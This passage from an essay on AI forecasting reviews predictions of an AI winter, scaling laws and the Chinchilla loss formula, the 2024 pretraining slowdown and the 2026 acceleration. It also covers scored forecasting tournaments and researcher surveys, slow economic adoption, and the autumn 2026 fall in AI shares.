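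It is also hard to tell how difficult a forecast was without a simple one to compare it with. After four rounds of questions, RAND's panel of experts expected a world population of about 5.1 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Simply extending the growth rate of the early 1960s, roughly 2 per cent a year, would have given a closer estimate of about 6.4 billion. Forecasts of human-level AI can't be compared in this way, because there is no past series of such machines to extend.

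Forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the original teams nor their funders ever checked the forecasts in even the best-known long-range studies. Studies in which one forecasting method seemed to beat another were rarely designed to show why, or whether that method would work on other kinds of questions.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions with fixed answers and scoring the results. But when he published his main findings in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due. Most of the forecasts he called long-term covered three to five years. These were closer to chance than the one- and two-year forecasts, though Muehlhauser found the difference smaller than he had expected. The best evidence on expert forecasting therefore covered events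 a few years away, while nearly every debated forecast of human-level AI had looked decades ahead.

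## 2012–2026: a boom in which most forecasts were too low

The boom that began in 2012 is the first in which people have made and scored large numbers of precise, short-range forecasts about AI. Most of the scored forecasts of AI's capabilities were too low. Critics who warned of another AI winter also underestimated AI's progress, though some of their technical objections were sound.

### Predictions of another winter

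In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published a blog post called *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way*. His main technical argument was that deep learning scaled badly. The network that won the 2012 image contest had about 60 million adjustable parameters, and he asked whether models a thousand times larger were a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred times. He also pointed to self-driving cars, which companies had promised within a few years. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March. He compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen, though nobody can predict when.

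He was right that the cars would take longer than promised. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving venture in 2022. But the rest of the field did not have a similar setback. Nine months after his post, OpenAI announced GPT-2, arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs.

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten limits of the method. He argued that neural networks needed enormous numbers of examples, coped badly with unfamiliar situations, could not tell causes from correlations, and gave answers that people could not fully trust. He warned that excessive hype might bring on another AI winter, and he wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. His point about trust has held up better than his point about examples, which soon mattered less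 in practice. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3 (2020) could pick up a new task from a few examples, although it had first learned from hundreds of billions of words.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, set out to explain why people keep expecting too much. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) she described four fallacies:

1. Success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
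2. What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
3. A program that gets a high score on a test of "understanding" understands.
4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine can have it without a body.

Mitchell gave no date for a winter, so only her reasons can be tested. The second has held up well. Alexander pointed out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that by 2023 AI could write a high-school history essay but could not fold laundry as well as a person. The first has held up worst, because models that began by learning the narrow task of predicting the next word went on to translate, write programs and prove theorems. They did so without bodies, so the fourth fallacy is not much of an obstacle, at least in mathematics.

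In March 2022 Marcus went further in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Researchers had found that models' ability to predict text improved at a steady rate as the models got larger. Marcus objected that this was only an observed pattern and might not continue, and that predicting text is different from understanding it. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. His objection still matters, though, because the steady rate is the main evidence that today's forecasters have and Simon lacked in 1960.

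### Scaling laws

The quantity that improves steadily is called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for every word in a text, and a lower loss is better. If a model gave three correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.53. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.

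A scaling law relates loss to the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential one in 2020. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is not perfectly predictable.

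Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This makes the second term 0.083 and the third 0.163, for a loss of about 1.94. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so making both ten times larger takes a hundred times as much. The two terms then fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss only to 1.75.

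Piekniewski was therefore right about diminishing returns. The first hundredfold increase raises the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token from about 14 per cent to 16 per cent. But he could not have known in 2018 how much such small improvements in prediction would be worth.

With a scaling law, a company can train small models, fit a curve, and forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Money depended on this precise, short-range forecast, and nobody in 1960 could have made one like it.

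But the forecast was of loss, and buyers and sponsors care about what a model can do. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce important new mathematics. OpenAI admits that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. Forecasters of computer chess had the same difficulty. They could calculate how much computation a deeper search would take, but not how deep a search was needed.

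In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used projections of computing power to forecast that human-level AI would arrive in the 2050s. She estimated in several ways how much computing power it would need, for example by comparison with the human brain, and projected when that much would be available, allowing for better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her method anticipated the boom but her date was about twenty years too late. That verdict is partly a forecast, since it relies on newer estimates of when human-level AI will arrive.

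### The slowdown in pretraining

Late in 2024, AI seemed to have hit Marcus's wall. Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed by their largest recent training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts that OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4 improved on it by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The newsletter also gave a less gloomy explanation, that companies were keeping their largest models to themselves and using them to train cheaper ones.

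In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They show that the slowdown was real, at least at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

The models still became far more capable in those years, mainly because of a second stage called reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Loss leaves this stage out, as Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI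 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

With almost the same loss as GPT-4o, o3 scored 22 points higher. It also beat GPT-4.5, which was better at predicting text.

Marcus was partly right, because pretraining did run into trouble for a while at a leading company. But anyone who concluded that AI as a whole would stall was wrong, because progress continued by another method. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says the 2022 essay was about the limits of pure scaling, and credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 give him some support, because the proof checker Lean is a symbolic program. But neural networks did most of the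 work of finding the proofs, a task at which symbolic programs had failed.

### A trend that changed in 2026

In early 2026 progress in pretraining sped up again. Cotra, by then at the evaluation group METR, analysed OpenAI's figures with two colleagues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the published models, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the first line for nine months would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, whereas the second line gives almost 0.12.

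A scaling law can't be used to predict the arrival of a better training method, because its constants describe one method and a better one has different constants. If the method had stayed the same, each increase in computing power should have produced less improvement than the one before, so a forecaster would have expected progress to slow.

The break's implications for 2027 depend on its cause, which is disputed. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to AI doing some of the work. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This explanation fits the near-standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 well. If it is right, the steep line reflects catching up and should flatten.

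The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. One worry is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, but it did so with GPT-4o in 2024, so the change can't easily explain a break in 2026. Two broader measures of ability don't show the same break. In a research note of 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

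A similar dispute concerns Anthropic. METR studied the company from the inside and estimated that its models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. That would make the acceleration a one-time gain for each company, whereas under METR's explanation better models could speed up research and lead to further acceleration.

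### The scored forecasts

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament on AI from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The tournament had prize money and 111 questions, with deadlines six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

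Each forecast gave a probability for every part of a range of possible results, so Prieto tested for bias by checking where the true results fell. If forecasters are unbiased, the true result should land in the top half of their range half the time, in the top tenth a tenth of the time, and so on. Over all the questions together, it did, but this hid two opposite errors. AI improved faster than forecast on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than forecast. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, came in slightly below forecast, though possibly by chance.

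The forecasts were also not very accurate. A forecast that treated every result in the range as equally likely would score 0. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site, and about 30 per cent scored below 0. Some of the overestimates are weak evidence about AI. For example, one set of questions concerned a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

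Surveys of AI researchers became inaccurate later, and their errors were larger. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. In 2023 Alexander scored their median answers and found that six were too early and six too late. Grace repeated the questions with 740 researchers in the summer of 2022. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median answer and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so soon. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT achieved five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

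Alexander thinks that people without a worked-out view pick a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the current date. If a milestone is reached in 2023, someone who always answers "six years" will have been off by one year in 2016 and by five in 2022. His evidence is that the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, even though AI had advanced a great deal.

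After ChatGPT's release, researchers moved their dates earlier. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues reported that 2,778 researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. But the newer survey also asked about the full automation of every occupation, and the date for that was 2116. Neither date deserves much confidence, because the two questions are nearly the same and the answers are 69 years apart.

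In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Many of the forecasts came from a panel that puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he was also assessing his own forecasts.

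| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
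| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annual rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most, but the actual score was still more than three years ahead of it. He had expected 97 per cent in 2030. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers had expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. An OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

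Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when it appeared in 2025, has been fairly accurate. Events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it predicted, though revenue has grown faster. It predicted that the largest AI company would be making $38 billion a year in September 2026, and the actual figure was about $65 billion.

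Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had guessed it would settle between the old rate and the new, but the new rate continued. He had also thought of test scores as rising by a fixed number of points, but at low scores they tend to multiply, so going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests why the best general forecasters did so badly. Most forecasting questions are about the next few months, in which things usually change less than people expect, so good forecasters learn to predict little change. This works until something large happens. If an event has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always gives it zero has about a two in three chance of a perfect record after twenty years, and would then look better than a colleague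 who correctly said 2 per cent.

Todd's results are less conclusive than the number of questions suggests, because the questions are not independent. If AI progress speeds up in general, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. His results are in effect several measurements of one large surprise over 18 months.

### Slow effects from fast progress

A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, four had failed because they were too optimistic. Three of those four were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 per cent of code, and join the workforce as independent agents in 2025.

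Geoffrey Hinton made the forecast about radiologists in 2016 and gave it about five years. He was roughly right about where computer vision was going, but wrong about how hospitals would respond. In remarks quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton calls the forecast "way early" and explains that faster and cheaper reading of scans led hospitals to do more scans, so they did not need fewer radiologists. He also says he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans and never talked to patients.

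Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a general case of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

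METR's best-known chart shows the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. It rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for a model released in February 2026, though Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour figure had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. These tasks are self-contained and easy to mark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found from data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google that AI could handle only much shorter tasks there. He says the gap between AI's performance on this work and the forecasts was growing.

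In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Hanania accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Most forecasters had expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd counts this among the things they got right.

AI adoption has been slow only compared with what AI can do. Revenue and the share of work done with AI beat the forecasts in Todd's collection. Kapoor and colleagues' argument probably applies better to hospitals and government offices than to AI companies, which have few old routines to change and strong reasons to use their own models. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence would follow.

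### Falling shares and rising revenue

Spending on AI has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews, a former AI sceptic, puts the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews adds that two of the best forecasters of events in 2025 went wrong mainly by underestimating how much AI companies would earn.

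AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq was slightly below its level a month earlier.

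The technology was still advancing and its sales were still growing. On 17 November the chip maker Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year before, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Between those dates, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called *the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The shares fell below their offer price within a week but were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December.

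Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Any of these worries could prove justified even if the models kept improving.

Technical progress could even cause investment to collapse. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a data centre whose chips last five years, and expects to earn $30 billion a year from it after running costs. Over five years it would make $50 billion in profit. Then rivals find a cheaper way to do the same work. Prices halve and customers use 20 per cent more. If running costs fall in proportion to revenue, the company now earns $18 billion a year, or $90 billion over five years, and loses $10 billion.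 If it borrowed the money, its lenders may refuse to finance the next data centre.

Something similar ruined Lisp machine makers in the 1980s, when ordinary computers became good enough to replace their machines. On a larger scale, the Nasdaq fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, and many internet companies failed, while the number of internet users kept growing.

Investment can continue after share prices fall. Companies with large revenues can keep building for some time, while those that depend on new loans or share sales would have to stop first. But a long shortage of money would eventually affect the technology too. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that, with the same training method, further improvements in prediction need ever more computing power. A company that couldn't afford it would have to find better methods instead.
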